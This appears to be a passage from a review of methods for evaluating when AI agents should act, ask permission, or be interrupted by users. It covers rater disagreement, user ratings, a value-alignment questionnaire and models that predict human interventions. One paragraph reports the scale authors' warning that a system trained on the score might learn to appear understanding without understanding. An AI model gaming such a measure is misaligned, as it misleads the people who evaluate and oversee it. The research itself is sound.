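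Matched pairs test whether the system responds to the feature itself, but a response in the intended direction isn't necessarily correct. Every model acted less often when the user had not asked for the action, by at least 78 percentage points. A majority of annotators still favoured acting in 8 of those 12 scenarios. They may have thought that someone who asks for a calendar check would be glad to have a conflict fixed. In these pairs, a cautious model gets the top score for responsiveness while doing something the raters would consider unnecessary.

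The pairs are also hard to construct. On review, Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs about costly mistakes and irreversible actions also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. When he removed these pairs, the average effect of higher stakes on GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of acting shrank from 41.7 to 12.0 percentage points, while the effect on Claude Opus 4.8's rate grew from 65 to 100.

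Raters who approve of a model's answers about what an agent should do have not yet evaluated the decisions it makes when it has to act. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks that the models had to carry out with simulated tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that agreed with the annotators most, chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements on these scenarios, but stopped to ask the user in 4.2% of runs when it did the tasks itself. The study doesn't show what caused the drop, because several things differed between the two settings, including whether the model saw a proposed action.

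### Raters who can't agree on the moment

Pochampally's annotators each judged a single proposed action. Modgil's three annotators had the harder job of deciding when to interrupt an agent during a long task. They read a record of 56 steps in which a Claude model tried to fix a bug in astropy, a software library for astronomers. It struggled for much of the run but eventually succeeded. For each step, the annotators answered yes or no to three questions:

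- Should the agent pause, because it is about to repeat a failing strategy or do damage?
- Should it reflect, because it is grinding on without considering alternatives?
- Should it clarify what it doesn't understand before going on?

The instructions said that intervening should be the exception. Even so, one annotator's first attempt marked 53 of the 56 steps as needing clarification, apparently because they thought they were supposed to describe each step. Modgil discarded these answers and had the annotator start again with clearer instructions. The final counts were still far apart:

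| Steps flagged | Annotator A | Annotator B | Annotator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reflect | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Clarify | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Any of the three | 8 | 6 | 15 |

No step had flags from all three annotators, and only six had flags from two, so alpha for whether to intervene at a given step was only 0.047. Agreement on the type of intervention was also poor, with an alpha of 0.226 for "reflect" and −0.106 (below chance) for "clarify". Annotator C never chose "pause", so the data provide little evidence about agreement on it.

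The study covers only one task and is so small that a single step can change the results a great deal. Annotators A and B agreed most, with a kappa of 0.35, but flagging one fewer step in common would have lowered it to 0.19, and one more would have raised it to 0.51. The study shows that careful people with the same instructions can disagree about when to intervene, but not how much they disagree in general.

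Counting exact matches may also make the disagreement look worse than it was. If one annotator flags step 41 and another flags step 42 because they have both lost patience with the same failing approach, this counts as a disagreement at both steps. Modgil notes that the annotators broadly agreed on the troubled stretch of the run, roughly steps 29 to 50. As Teegavarapu and colleagues found with robots, people tend to take over after progress has stalled, and there may be no single step during a stall when intervening is clearly right. Asking annotators which stretch of the run needed an intervention might therefore produce better agreement than asking about every step.

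Modgil also tested software that estimated an agent's "frustration" from its actions and called for an intervention when the estimate was high. The second version of the article opens with an erratum about this software. The estimate rose to its maximum and stayed there because the code that should have lowered it over time never ran, and the software had no way to register a recovery. Modgil had first attributed the result to the agents' failure to recover from setbacks. The annotators' labels did not involve this software, so the error doesn't affect the agreement results.

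### Raters who know what the user wants

Pochampally's and Modgil's annotators had to decide for themselves what a reasonable user would want, but Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, told their raters what the user wanted. They asked 30 students and professionals who were familiar with language models to take the place of a described user. In one scenario, the user wants an assistant to book 15-minute review sessions for a language class, and to ask for confirmation before adding each one. One agent asks first, while the other books the session and then reports it.

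Each participant saw four comparisons between two agents that did equally good work, and for each one answered the question "Going forward, which AI would you want to hand this task to?" In two of the comparisons, the user wanted to approve the action first. In the other two, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking.

Participants chose the agent that followed the user's wishes in 88.3% of the 120 comparisons. They had stated their own preferences for such tasks before the survey. They chose the agent that followed the user's wishes in 85.7% of comparisons (48 of 56) where those wishes matched their own preferences, and in 90.6% (58 of 64) where the two differed.

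If raters had been falling back on their own preferences, they should have done better when the user's wishes matched theirs. They did five percentage points worse, but with so few choices that gap could easily be chance. There are also too few choices to rule out a modest effect of the raters' own preferences. A rough 95% interval for the gap includes raters doing up to seven points better when the wishes matched, and it would be wider if it accounted for each person making several choices.

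The result shows that people can apply an instruction they disagree with, at least when they can see it while judging and only one of the two agents follows it. This is encouraging for evaluations that can state the relevant preference outright. The raters did not have to infer what the user wanted from past behaviour, which is usually the difficult part of judging for someone else.

Even a clear statement of a preference may leave out how much it matters. Oh and colleagues also asked participants to choose between an agent that followed the user's wishes about approval but did incomplete work, and one that ignored those wishes but did the work perfectly. When the user had required approval, 68.3% of choices favored the agent that followed the user's wishes. When the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking, only 15.0% did, and the rest favored the agent that asked unnecessarily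 but completed the work. The descriptions stated what the user wanted, but participants had to decide for themselves how much completeness to give up for it.

Raters of the flight booking would have the same problem. Suppose we tell them that the user cares about emissions, and that cost and speed matter in a ratio of 3 to 2, as in the true weights. The train is the better choice only if the weight on emissions is above about 0.32. A user with a weight of 0.25 and one with a weight of 0.50 could both say that they care about emissions, but the first should take the flight. Raters who don't know the weight will have to guess it, so their answers will partly reflect their own priorities.

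Participants disagreed when the description said nothing about the user's preference. In three such scenarios, they chose between immediate help, which meant a ten-minute interruption, and overnight help. Both options met the user's deadlines and no preference was stated, so neither choice was a mistake. Participants chose overnight help 64.4% of the time. One who wanted immediate help explained that they could then correct the agent if it went in the wrong direction.

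Participants' trust in an agent also differed from their rating of its latest action. In one set of week-long records, the agent followed the user's wishes, ignored them once, then followed them again. Participants rated the appropriateness of the last action 4.71 out of 5 on average, but their average trust in the agent was 3.43, down from 4.43 before the lapse. Trust ratings therefore depend on the agent's history, even when the decision being evaluated is a good one.

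Language models could provide such ratings more cheaply, but their ratings seem not to reflect some of what people notice. Oh and colleagues had two models rate how much a simulated user should trust various agents. Across runs, these ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the quality of the agents' work, but only 0.23 with how often the agents followed the user's wishes about approval (1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none). Human participants, by contrast, lowered their trust sharply after a single lapse, even when the work was correct.

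### Error or a real difference

Two raters may disagree about the flight because one misread the fares, because they understand "step in" differently, or because one cares more about emissions. Better instructions and more raters can reduce the first two kinds of disagreement. The third reflects a difference in preferences, so removing it would discard information the evaluation is meant to measure.

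Some items have a right answer, so disagreement on them must be error. Twelve of Pochampally's scenarios leave out a necessary fact by design. In one, the user asks the agent to archive the final report, but two files have that name and both were edited the same day, so the agent needs to ask which one the user means. A majority of annotators chose to request the missing fact in 8 of the 12 scenarios and to act in 3, and the remaining scenario had no majority. All ten models requested the fact in all 12. A few items like these, mixed in with the rest, give a rough idea of how attentive the raters are.

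Most decisions have no known correct answer, so researchers can estimate random error by asking the same person the same question twice. If two raters shared the same views and differed only by random error, they should disagree with each other about as often as each disagrees with their own earlier answers. Any disagreement beyond that comes from stable differences between the raters.

Pochampally's data allow a rough version of this test, because 16 of his scenarios are rewordings of others. Annotators responded differently to the two wordings 16.7% of the time, while pairs of annotators disagreed with each other in 34.4% of scenarios on average. On these figures, about half of the disagreement between annotators comes from inconsistency, and the other half reflects lasting differences between them.

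That estimate is uncertain because it rests on 48 comparisons, and the reworded scenarios may have been easier or harder than the rest. Rewording a scenario can also change its meaning, which would make annotators look less consistent than they are, while remembering their first answers would make them look more consistent.

In *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) asked 10 people which of five actions they would want a robot to take in each of 1,800 scenes, and showed each person 20 of the same scenes twice without telling them. The participants were choosing for themselves, but the method would work equally well for third-party raters. Zhang and colleagues gave less weight to participants who answered inconsistently, assuming they were less reliable. This may be unfair to people who had no strong preference. Participants could select several actions if they liked them equally,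 and they selected 2.24 on average, so some may have changed their answers because the options were close.

A difference is also more likely to be real if something else about the person predicts it, since random slips shouldn't depend on personality. Zhang and colleagues gave models a profile of each participant, with information such as personality and trust in robots, and this improved the models' predictions of the participant's choices. For example, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 64.13 to 73.85 out of 100. However, the researchers report the most successful kind of profile for each combination of participant and model, which exaggerates the benefit. The scoring also rewards models for selecting more actions. Under its formula, a model that selected all five actions every time would score roughly 80 without knowing anything about the participant, so the profiles may have helped partly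 by leading models to select more actions.

Repeat ratings can fail to reveal that someone has misunderstood a question, because they can misunderstand it the same way twice. Modgil's annotator who marked 53 of the 56 steps might well have done so again, and would have appeared to be a very consistent rater with unusual views. The problem was noticeable because the annotator's answers barely varied with what the agent was doing.

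If a rater's answer changes between the two versions in a matched pair, which differ in only one feature, that feature probably matters to them, and raters who respond to it differently are likely to have different views about it. Someone who is strict about everything is strict about both versions, so general strictness is less likely to be mistaken for a view about the feature. In Pochampally's 12 pairs about whether the user had asked for the action, one annotator's "act" responses fell by a net of 1 when the user hadn't asked, and another's fell by 7. Slips alone are unlikely to explain so wide a gap, so the two annotators probably disagree about how much freedom an assistant should have.

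An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because both versions may be on the same side of the rater's threshold. A majority of Pochampally's annotators favoured acting in only 10% of the low-stakes scenarios and in none of the high-stakes ones. They may have cared a great deal about the stakes, but their answers had little room to become more cautious. Graded intervention ratings would help, since a rater could move from 3 to 4 without crossing the threshold. Showing each pair twice would also help distinguish a consistent response to the feature from a slip on one version.

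How researchers should combine raters' answers depends on whether the raters disagree because of mistakes or because they have different preferences. A majority vote is usually more accurate than one person's answer when raters share a view and make independent mistakes, but it discards the minority's preferences when raters want different things. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one of Pochampally's annotators 77.9% of the time and with another 52.7%, so its measured performance depends heavily on which annotator it is compared with. Modgil suggests keeping the full distribution of answers, for example by recording that two-thirds of raters wanted to intervene. This preserves the disagreement but doesn't show which raters a particular user resembles.

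## Ratings by the users themselves

When users rate decisions made on their behalf, nobody has to guess whose priorities count. But users can be poor judges. They may not know what their options involve, and they may approve of a decision because the system explained it well or because they helped set the system up.

### What users know and what can mislead them

Users often have reasons that others wouldn't guess. In the care-planning study by Sim and colleagues, where people trained an agent to speak for them on resuscitation, one woman chose resuscitation in most scenarios although she thought it was not very effective. She wanted her children to know that the doctors had tried, so that they wouldn't feel guilty. A third-party rater who saw only her choices would probably conclude that she wanted to live as long as possible. Even people close to a patient make such mistakes. Sim and colleagues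 cite an estimate that human proxies misrepresent patients' wishes in about a third of cases.

Users may still lack facts that would change their answer. Another participant said she would accept resuscitation if she could expect to return to normal, but refuse it if she would end up on a tube in intensive care until she died. She didn't know from the scenario which outcome to expect, so her answer depended partly on a guess about her prognosis. People may also have no settled view on unfamiliar topics. One participant in the home-energy study, *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, described her opinion of a proposed tariff as a "50/50 grey area".

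Users may also approve of a decision for reasons unrelated to how well it fits their preferences. If they read the system's answer before forming their own, it may influence what they decide. Users who have spent an hour setting up an assistant have a reason to want it to work. Users may also approve of a description of themselves because it is flattering. When a draft description in the home-energy study called one man environmentally responsible, he remarked that "whether I really am is another matter", but other users may not question a compliment.

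Researchers have noticed that users can be content with decisions that don't match what they wanted. For *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants* (2020), Chiang, Chou and colleagues invited 20 people to a laboratory furnished as a living room. In each of 12 scenarios, a moderator gave the participant an intention to switch on an appliance, such as the light after waking up. A researcher then operated the appliances, playing the part of a system that predicts what people want. Some actions came early or late, and others were based on a wrong prediction.

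Because the moderator had assigned the intentions, the researchers knew which predictions were false. Participants generally didn't consider the resulting actions improper if they seemed reasonable or potentially useful. The system also announced its confidence, which influenced how participants judged its actions. Similarly, a user who wanted the train might accept the flight because booking it was a sensible guess. The user would then be judging whether the assistant acted reasonably, which would be little evidence of the user's weights.

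The participants may have been more tolerant than real residents would be, because an unwanted fan in a laboratory doesn't keep anyone awake or cost anyone money, and the intentions weren't really their own. Chiang and colleagues' findings also come from interviews, so they don't show how often people forgave a false prediction.

### Agreeing with an agent that explains itself

In Sim and colleagues' study, the agent gave reasons for its decisions, and those reasons could have changed participants' minds. The 15 participants, all aged 40 or over, first told the agent which activities and goals of care mattered to them. They also rated, from 1 to 10, how they would balance a longer life against pain and against cost. In each of five scenarios, before seeing the agent's recommendation, they recorded whether they would want resuscitation. They then read the agent's reasons and said whether its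 decision matched what they would want.

Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions, or 86.7%. Their earlier choices make it possible to break this figure down:

| Participant's own choice and the agent's | Participant's verdict | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Agreed | 56 |
| Different | Agreed | 9 |
| Different | Disagreed | 10 |

Participants therefore made the same choice as the agent in only 56 cases, or 74.7%. In another nine cases, they accepted a recommendation that contradicted the choice they had just recorded.

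A simple rule that gave everyone the most common answer in each scenario would have matched 53 choices, just three short of the 56 matches, without using any information about the individual. This comparison slightly favours the rule, because somebody would have to know the most common answers in advance.

The agent did better than the rule in some scenarios and worse in others. In the scenario of incurable cancer with one to two years to live, participants split 8 to 7 and the agent matched 12 of their choices, which suggests that it was using what they had told it. When the patient was bedbound after chemotherapy, 12 of the 15 participants refused resuscitation, but the agent recommended it to six people and matched only eight choices. Its matches did not increase with training, from 12 in the first scenario to 12 in the last, but the scenarios differed too much for this to show that training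 had failed.

It is hard to tell whether the agent's explanation changed what participants wanted in the nine reversals or helped them see what they had wanted all along. One woman said it gave her words for what she was feeling. Another participant complained that the agent was too agreeable and should have challenged him more. Sim and colleagues conclude that participants and the agent probably influenced each other.

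A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to hear the agent argue either for or against resuscitation. If both groups came to agree with the agent equally often, persuasion would be the likelier explanation. Asking them again a few weeks later, without the agent, would show whether their new views had lasted. Sim and colleagues did neither, as each participant attended a single workshop. Even the 56 matches aren't entirely free of the agent's influence, because participants had already read four of its explanations by the fifth scenario.

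Nine of the 15 participants edited a preference at some point, and Sim and colleagues found that some did so deliberately to steer the agent's reasoning. Two participants revised their stated preferences after disagreeing with the agent. They may have changed their minds, or they may have been trying to correct the agent. An edit is therefore not always evidence that a person's value weights have changed.

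### Agents that people helped to build

The home-energy study compared how well people thought an agent represented them with how it answered new questions. Its 12 participants, all UK residents, completed a survey about their values, personality and home, and a language model used their responses to write a description of each person. In an interview of about an hour, participants corrected the description, answered questions about energy and saw how an agent based on the description answered the same questions. If the agent's answers differed too much from the participant's, the interviewer used the participant's comments to revise the description and, if time allowed, tested the agent again.

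Participants later received a survey with five new scenarios, which their agents answered separately. The survey also asked participants whether the final version of their agent represented their preferences well. Ten strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. They gave these ratings without seeing how their agents had answered the new scenarios.

The agents' answers were a mixed match. For some participants, the agent supported and opposed the same proposals as they did, while for others it was on the opposite side almost every time. Only once did one of the pair strongly support a proposal that the other strongly opposed, but milder disagreements were common. The agents also differed from the people in consistent ways:

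- People sometimes chose "neither support nor oppose", but agents never did.
- Agents were more likely to choose "strongly" over "somewhat".
- When a school offered cheap solar power, people asked for widely varying discounts between 0 and 10 pence per unit, while agents clustered around the middle of the scale.
- One proposal would slow the charging of electric cars by 25% during long periods of low renewable generation. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on it, the agent was in favour and the person was against.

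The interviews hadn't covered car charging, so the agents had no information about what participants thought of it. People who opposed the proposal worried about not having the car when they needed it, sometimes urgently, while the agents concentrated on the benefits to the electricity grid. Without specific information, the agents tended to rely on general principles, whereas people talked about their families and routines.

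Agents matched people best on questions where the people mostly agreed. An agent can answer such questions correctly with little information about its user, so a match is weak evidence that the description represents the person well. Participants couldn't notice this because each saw only their own agent. Each might have found their agent's answer reasonable, and only a comparison across all 12 shows that the agents leaned in the same direction.

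*Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* argues that the process of building the agents made people trust them too much, and calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had tested their agents on only a few questions, and the interviewer had usually fixed any bad answers, so by the end of the interview most participants had seen their agent do well. They may also have taken general statements as personal insights, as people do with horoscopes (the Barnum effect). They may have valued the agent more because they had helped to make it, and they may have wanted to hold the views it attributed to them.

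In one conversation, for example, a participant wanted poorer households to get discounted energy only at certain times of day, partly because this might discourage people from watching television all day. The participant's agent instead stressed how hard it could be for these households to change when they use electricity. The participant replied that the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want", although it had raised a concern that the participant hadn't mentioned.

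In other cases, the agent may have helped people work out what they thought. One man had objected to automatic control of appliances, but after reading his agent's answer he realised he objected only to control by a third party. His new view was more precise than the old one and compatible with it. An evaluator who saw only his approval of the answer couldn't tell his case from the previous one.

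The overtrust explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it because it had no comparison group of people who rated agents they hadn't helped to build. A simple check would be to show participants some answers from another person's agent without saying whose they were. If participants rated these as highly as answers from their own agent, personalisation would explain little of their approval.

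The survey answers also don't definitively measure what people wanted. One participant opposed discounted tariffs in the interview, and the interviewer updated the agent accordingly. In the survey, the agent followed this earlier view and opposed a similar proposal, but the participant was now neutral. Such changes of mind explain some of the mismatches, but they don't easily explain why all the disagreements about car charging ran in the same direction.

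### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

Users sometimes approve of a decision but reject the system's reasons for it, or the other way round. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested whether the decision or the reasons matter more to people choosing an AI advisor. Its 121 participants completed a standard questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each setting two values against each other. The researchers assumed that whichever value a participant had scored higher should decide the dilemma for them.

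One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, the three advisors responded as follows:

- The fully aligned advisor recommended the party, because being there shows that you care.
- The decision-aligned advisor also recommended the party, but because going would strengthen the participant's reputation.
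- The reason-aligned advisor recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

Each advisor kept the same role in all eight dilemmas. When participants were asked which one they would want to consult about a similar decision, they chose the reason-aligned advisor 40% of the time, the fully aligned one 31% and the decision-aligned one 29%. The reason-aligned advisor's lead over each of the others was statistically significant. The paper suggests that people may welcome a different recommendation if it appeals to values they share.

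But the result doesn't show that people choose advisors because of the advisors' reasons. The fully aligned and decision-aligned advisors made the same recommendation for different reasons, and participants chose each about 30% of the time. Nearly the same split would have occurred if participants had ignored the reasons and picked an advisor who recommended what they would do anyway, and the values questionnaire had predicted the wrong option for them 40% of the time. The reason-aligned advisor would then have received 40% of the choices and the other two about 30% each.

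The study can't rule this out, because it didn't record what participants would have done themselves. The paper acknowledges that people's measured values may not match the decisions they would make. For example, a person can rate caring for others above achievement on a questionnaire and still stay at home to prepare the presentation. It would have helped to include a fourth advisor who recommended staying at home for the sake of achievement. If reasons matter, participants who wanted to stay at home should have preferred the advisor who appealed to caring.

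The researchers then asked participants which advisor, if any, they would use for new tasks. For six tasks, such as screening job applicants or responding to an apology, participants chose an advisor to consult and one to act on their behalf. For five messages from friends seeking advice, they could write the reply themselves or have an advisor draft it for them to review. The last two columns of the table show the fully aligned advisor's lead over each of the others, in percentage points, among participants who chose an advisor.

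| | Chose no advisor | Lead over reason-aligned | Lead over decision-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a dilemma | Not an option | −8.3 | +1.9 |
| Consult on a task | 12% | +6.7 | +7.7 |
| Draft a message | 27% | +8.9 | +5.9 |
| Act for the participant | 38% | +1.6 | −1.0 |

The reason-aligned advisor lost its lead in the new tasks, where no difference between advisors was statistically significant. Across the three roles, preferences shifted by 12.9 points from the reason-aligned advisor towards the fully aligned one. Giving the advisors more control may have caused this, but participants also had to choose without seeing what the advisors would recommend.

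The opt-out rates are easier to interpret. Participants considered the same six tasks when they decided whom to consult and whom to let act, so differences between tasks can't explain the increase from 12% for consulting to 38% for acting. The 27% for drafting is harder to compare because the tasks were different. People who put one value far above its rival were also more likely to refuse help with consulting and drafting. Between the third of participants with the weakest priorities and the third with the strongest, the opt-out rate rose from 5% to 17% for consulting and from 16% to 41% for drafting. There was no clear trend for acting.

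All the tasks were hypothetical, so the rates may not predict what people would delegate in practice. Still, the rates suggest that users may give a high intervention rating because they are reluctant to let an assistant act, even when they would welcome the same choice as advice.

### A questionnaire on perceived alignment

In most of these studies, the researchers wrote their own questions, which makes the results hard to compare. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a standard questionnaire, the Perceived Value Alignment Scale. It measures how far people think a system shares their values, goals and preferences, based on what they have seen it do.

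The researchers collected 1,429 items from existing questionnaires on related subjects, such as teamwork with AI. They reworded the items to suit any system and removed repetitive, irrelevant or overly specific ones, which left 274. Seven experts rated how relevant each item was to value alignment, and the 106 items with an average rating above the midpoint went on to testing.

In the first test, 601 people completed the survey and passed its checks, although the paper's abstract gives the number as 607. Each person watched or read one of six scenarios, such as a ride in an autonomous car or a chat with a travel agent, and rated all 106 items. After removing careless responses, the researchers analysed 518. They used exploratory factor analysis to look for groups of items whose answers tend to rise and fall together, and found two main groups. They kept the 15 items that clearly belonged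 to one group or the other.

The same two groups of items appeared again in a second sample of 259 people, after the researchers dropped two more items, one redundant and the other only weakly related to its group. The table paraphrases the 13 remaining items and marks with † those that also belong to a six-item short form.

| Value understanding: the system... | Value manifestation: the system... |
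|---|---|
| understands how its actions affect me † | prefers a different outcome from mine † |
| is aware of what our interaction means | interpreted my input in a disappointing way |
| understands things as a person would | wants to take an action that I reject † |
| can put itself in my position | led me away from what I wanted † |
| understands the world around us † | produced a result that missed my aim |
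| has an identity similar to mine | |
| knows why I prefer an action † | |
| noticed that we approached the goal differently | |

People answer each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The items on value manifestation all describe failures, so the researchers reverse those answers by subtracting them from 6. Each group's score is the average of its answers, and the overall score is the average of the two group scores. For example, a user who feels that the assistant understands them but has booked the wrong trip might score 4 for understanding and 2 for manifestation, which gives 3 overall. Hegemann and colleagues recommend reporting both group scores, since the overall score hides this difference.

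### What the scale adds to an intervention rating

Using several items reduces the effect of a slip or an odd reading of one question. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer related items, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. It is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters. Cronbach's alpha was 0.905 for value manifestation and 0.890 for value understanding. By a standard formula, a single typical item would have a reliability of only about 0.66 in the first group and about 0.50 in the second.

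The researchers also checked that scores changed when the system's behaviour did. They compared a car that waited for oncoming traffic before turning left with one that took a risk, and a travel agent that planned a budget trip to London with one that chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. On value manifestation, the careful car scored 0.81 standard deviations higher than the risky one, and the competent travel agent scored 0.96 higher. The differences in value understanding were smaller, at 0.24 and 0.45. A newly written question about intervention hasn't been tested this way, so a researcher can't be sure what a change in its answers means.

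The scale could also help separate a person's preferences from their intervention threshold, because none of its items is about whether they would step in. Ana and Ben, who had the same shortfall but different thresholds, would probably give very different intervention ratings but could still agree that the flight missed their aim. If Ben gave the flight a low intervention rating and a low score for value manifestation, a researcher could infer that he disliked the booking but not enough to change it. Hegemann and colleagues didn't include an intervention question, so nobody has yet tested the two together.

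But the scale may not separate differences in values from ordinary mistakes. A travel agent that picks the wrong city named London has made a mistake, regardless of its values or its user's. Of the measures the researchers compared with value manifestation, a measure of the system's reliability and competence correlated with it most strongly (0.67). A low score could therefore mean either that the assistant weighs emissions differently from the user or that it misread the date.

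The split between the two groups of items may also reflect their wording. Every item on value manifestation is negative and every item on value understanding is positive, and people often respond differently to negative statements whatever the subject. The risky car reduced one score much more than the other, which suggests that wording doesn't fully explain the split. Including positive and negative items in both groups would test this better.

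Participants in these tests judged scenarios they had watched or read, so the results didn't affect them. All of them spoke English and lived in the US or the UK. The scale has no established norms, so researchers can compare the scores of two systems, or two versions of one, but can't say whether a score of 3.8 is good. Because the items mostly concern the system's general behaviour, researchers also can't use a score to identify which of forty bookings was wrong.

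Above all, the scale measures what people perceive. Most participants in the home-energy study would probably have given their agents high scores, including some whose agents then answered new questions differently than they did. Hegemann and colleagues warn that a system trained to raise its score might learn to appear understanding instead of understanding people. They recommend that developers who use the scale in training combine it with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression.

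## Interventions observed while a system is working

A user who gives an agent a high rating may only be reporting a good impression, as some participants in the home-energy study seem to have done. Stepping in while an agent is working takes effort and changes the result, so people have little reason to do it unless they care what happens. It can also reveal what they wanted instead, as when a user cancels the flight and books the train.

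But we learn less when a user doesn't intervene than when a rater gives a low rating such as "certainly not", because the rater has at least looked at the decision. A user who lets the flight go through may have approved of it or been out of the room, and the log is the same either way.

### Twenty people and a web agent

Guo and colleagues recorded interventions in 400 web tasks. Each of the 20 participants did ten assigned tasks and ten of their own choosing. One assigned task was to find a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, highlighted each action it proposed, and participants could let it continue, pause it or take over at any time.

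Participants took more of the steps themselves in assigned tasks (1.6 out of 8.7 on average) than in tasks they chose (0.9 out of 7.0). If interventions mainly expressed preferences, we might expect the opposite, since people presumably care more about tasks they chose. But the assigned tasks were longer and may have been harder for the agent. The paper also reports a total of 1,476 human steps, but these averages imply about 500.

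Participants could attempt a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so the data may leave out some runs that went badly.

The researchers measured how often each person intervened, how many steps they took, how late in the task they took them and whether they then handed control back. A clustering method sorted the participants into four groups:

- "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, and then tended to finish the task themselves.
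- "Hands-on" users intervened often, and sometimes handed control back.
- "Hands-off" users let the agent do nearly everything.
- "Collaborative" users intervened selectively, earlier in the task, and consistently handed control back.

These are useful descriptions, but they don't establish that there are four types of user. The researchers set the number of groups to four, and the method would have returned three or five if they had chosen that number. Twenty people are also too few to settle the question.

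The researchers left the hands-off group out of their next experiment because its data contained no interventions to predict. The group's logs can't show whether its members were happy with the agent or just weren't watching it closely.

### How well models predicted interventions

Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. They tested the models on 251 steps, 37 of which had interventions. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

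| Predictor | Accuracy | Interventions predicted (of 37) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict no intervention | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 27B, before training | 23.9% | 34 | about 188 |
| Gemma 27B, after training | 85.3% | 8 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given two examples and allowed to reason | 64.1% | 21 | 74 |

The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4–63.4%, meaning percentage points over the same models before training. Untrained Gemma predicted an intervention at nearly every step, so much of its improvement came from learning that interventions are rare. After training, Gemma was exactly as accurate as a rule that never predicts an intervention.

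The trained Gemma model learned something about when users intervene. Half of the 16 interventions it predicted were correct, whereas random predictions would be correct only about one time in seven, the rate at which users intervened. But it missed 29 of the 37 actual interventions. Gemini, which was not trained on these data, had a slightly higher F1 score (0.318 against 0.302), which balances missed interventions against false alarms. The test included too few interventions to show clearly which model is better.

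The researchers also trained a separate model for each of the three groups that did intervene. The takeover group had only 11 intervention steps, and the model trained on hands-on users predicted this group's interventions better than the model trained on the group's own data. Users who seldom intervene provide little evidence about when they would intervene.

### Asking at predicted moments

The same team then built PlowPilot, a version of the agent that asks the user to step in only when a model predicts that they are likely to. Sixteen people used it for the same mix of tasks and answered six questions on a seven-point scale, including whether the agent's behaviour matched their preferences. Their ratings were 36.8% higher on average than those for the original agent. The average rating for whether the agent helped them finish faster than they would have alone, for example, rose from 4.05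 to 5.25.

The study provides only weak evidence that the predictions caused this increase. Only 4 of the 16 participants had taken part in the original study, and the other 12 had never used the original agent, so the comparison is mostly between different people at different times. The researchers describe no control group randomly assigned to the original agent. They combined the returning and new participants after a test found no significant difference between them, but a test with only four people in one group could easily miss a large difference.

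Guo and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to the predictions because the rest of the agent was unchanged. But PlowPilot also spared users from monitoring every step. An agent that asked equally rarely, but at random moments, might have pleased them just as much. The study could have tested this by including such an agent.

Prompts also change what an intervention means. Users of the original agent had to notice problems themselves, whereas PlowPilot directs their attention to particular steps. If it doesn't prompt the user about the flight, the user's failure to object is even weaker evidence of approval.

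### Learning from steps where nobody intervened

In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık try to extract information from the steps at which a person leaves a robot alone. Their model of the decision to intervene has four parts:

1. The person has an action in mind, which is usually a good one but may be a mistake.
2. They predict what the robot will do, based on what they have seen of it.
3. They compare the value of their own action with the average value of the actions they expect from the robot.
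4. They subtract the effort of taking over, c. The larger the result, the more likely they are to intervene.

For a given action that the person has in mind, the probability is:

P(intervene) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability, much like the logistic function in the graded model of ratings. The method calculates the overall probability of an intervention by averaging over the actions the person might have in mind.

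In the flight example, suppose that c is 0.10, that the user knows which option they prefer, and that we divide the gain minus c by 0.1 to set the amount of noise. A user who prefers the train and expects the assistant to book the flight would gain 0.21 by taking over, so they intervene with probability Φ(1.1) = 0.86. If they expect the assistant to book the train, they expect no gain from taking over and intervene with probability Φ(−1) = 0.16, even if the assistant is about to book the flight.

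The formula also lets a researcher learn from a user who does nothing. Suppose the researcher thinks it equally likely that the flight has a shortfall of 0.21 for the user or no shortfall at all, and knows that the user expects the flight. The user does nothing 14% of the time if the shortfall is 0.21 and 84% of the time if there is none. If the user does nothing, the probability that the shortfall is 0.21 therefore drops from 50% to 14%.

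This inference assumes that the user is watching. If there is a 50% chance they aren't, the probability drops only to 38%. *MILE* has no term for inattention, so it treats every step without an intervention as a decision not to intervene.

The values in the formula are unknown to the robot, so the method trains two neural networks together. The first estimates what the person would do and becomes the robot's new way of acting. The second estimates what the person expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both networks to fit when the person intervened, and also adjusts the first to fit the person's corrections.

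The researchers set c themselves instead of estimating it for each person. With one c for everyone, the method would tend to mistake a reluctance to make changes, such as Ben's in the earlier example, for satisfaction.

To test the predictions, the researchers asked 10 people to supervise a robot arm trying to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. Participants first saw three of the robot's attempts. They were not told how often to intervene, and did so in about 30–40% of steps. The model predicted interventions more accurately than both a rule that always predicted none and a neural network trained on earlier rounds. The paper charts the accuracies without giving figures, but the simple rule would have been right about 60–70% of the time, making it easier to beat than the equivalent rule in the web study, which was right 85.3% of the time.

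The robot task was also a favourable setting. Everyone had the same goal, and participants knew they were there to correct the robot, so differences in preference and lapses of attention probably mattered little. The paper's simulations were even more favourable, because the simulated people used the method's own formula to decide when to intervene. A separate test with a real person supervising was more demanding, and the robot reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts.

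*MILE* acknowledges that the model considers only the current moment, but people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. If someone puts up with several bad steps before taking over, the model counts those steps as evidence in the robot's favour.

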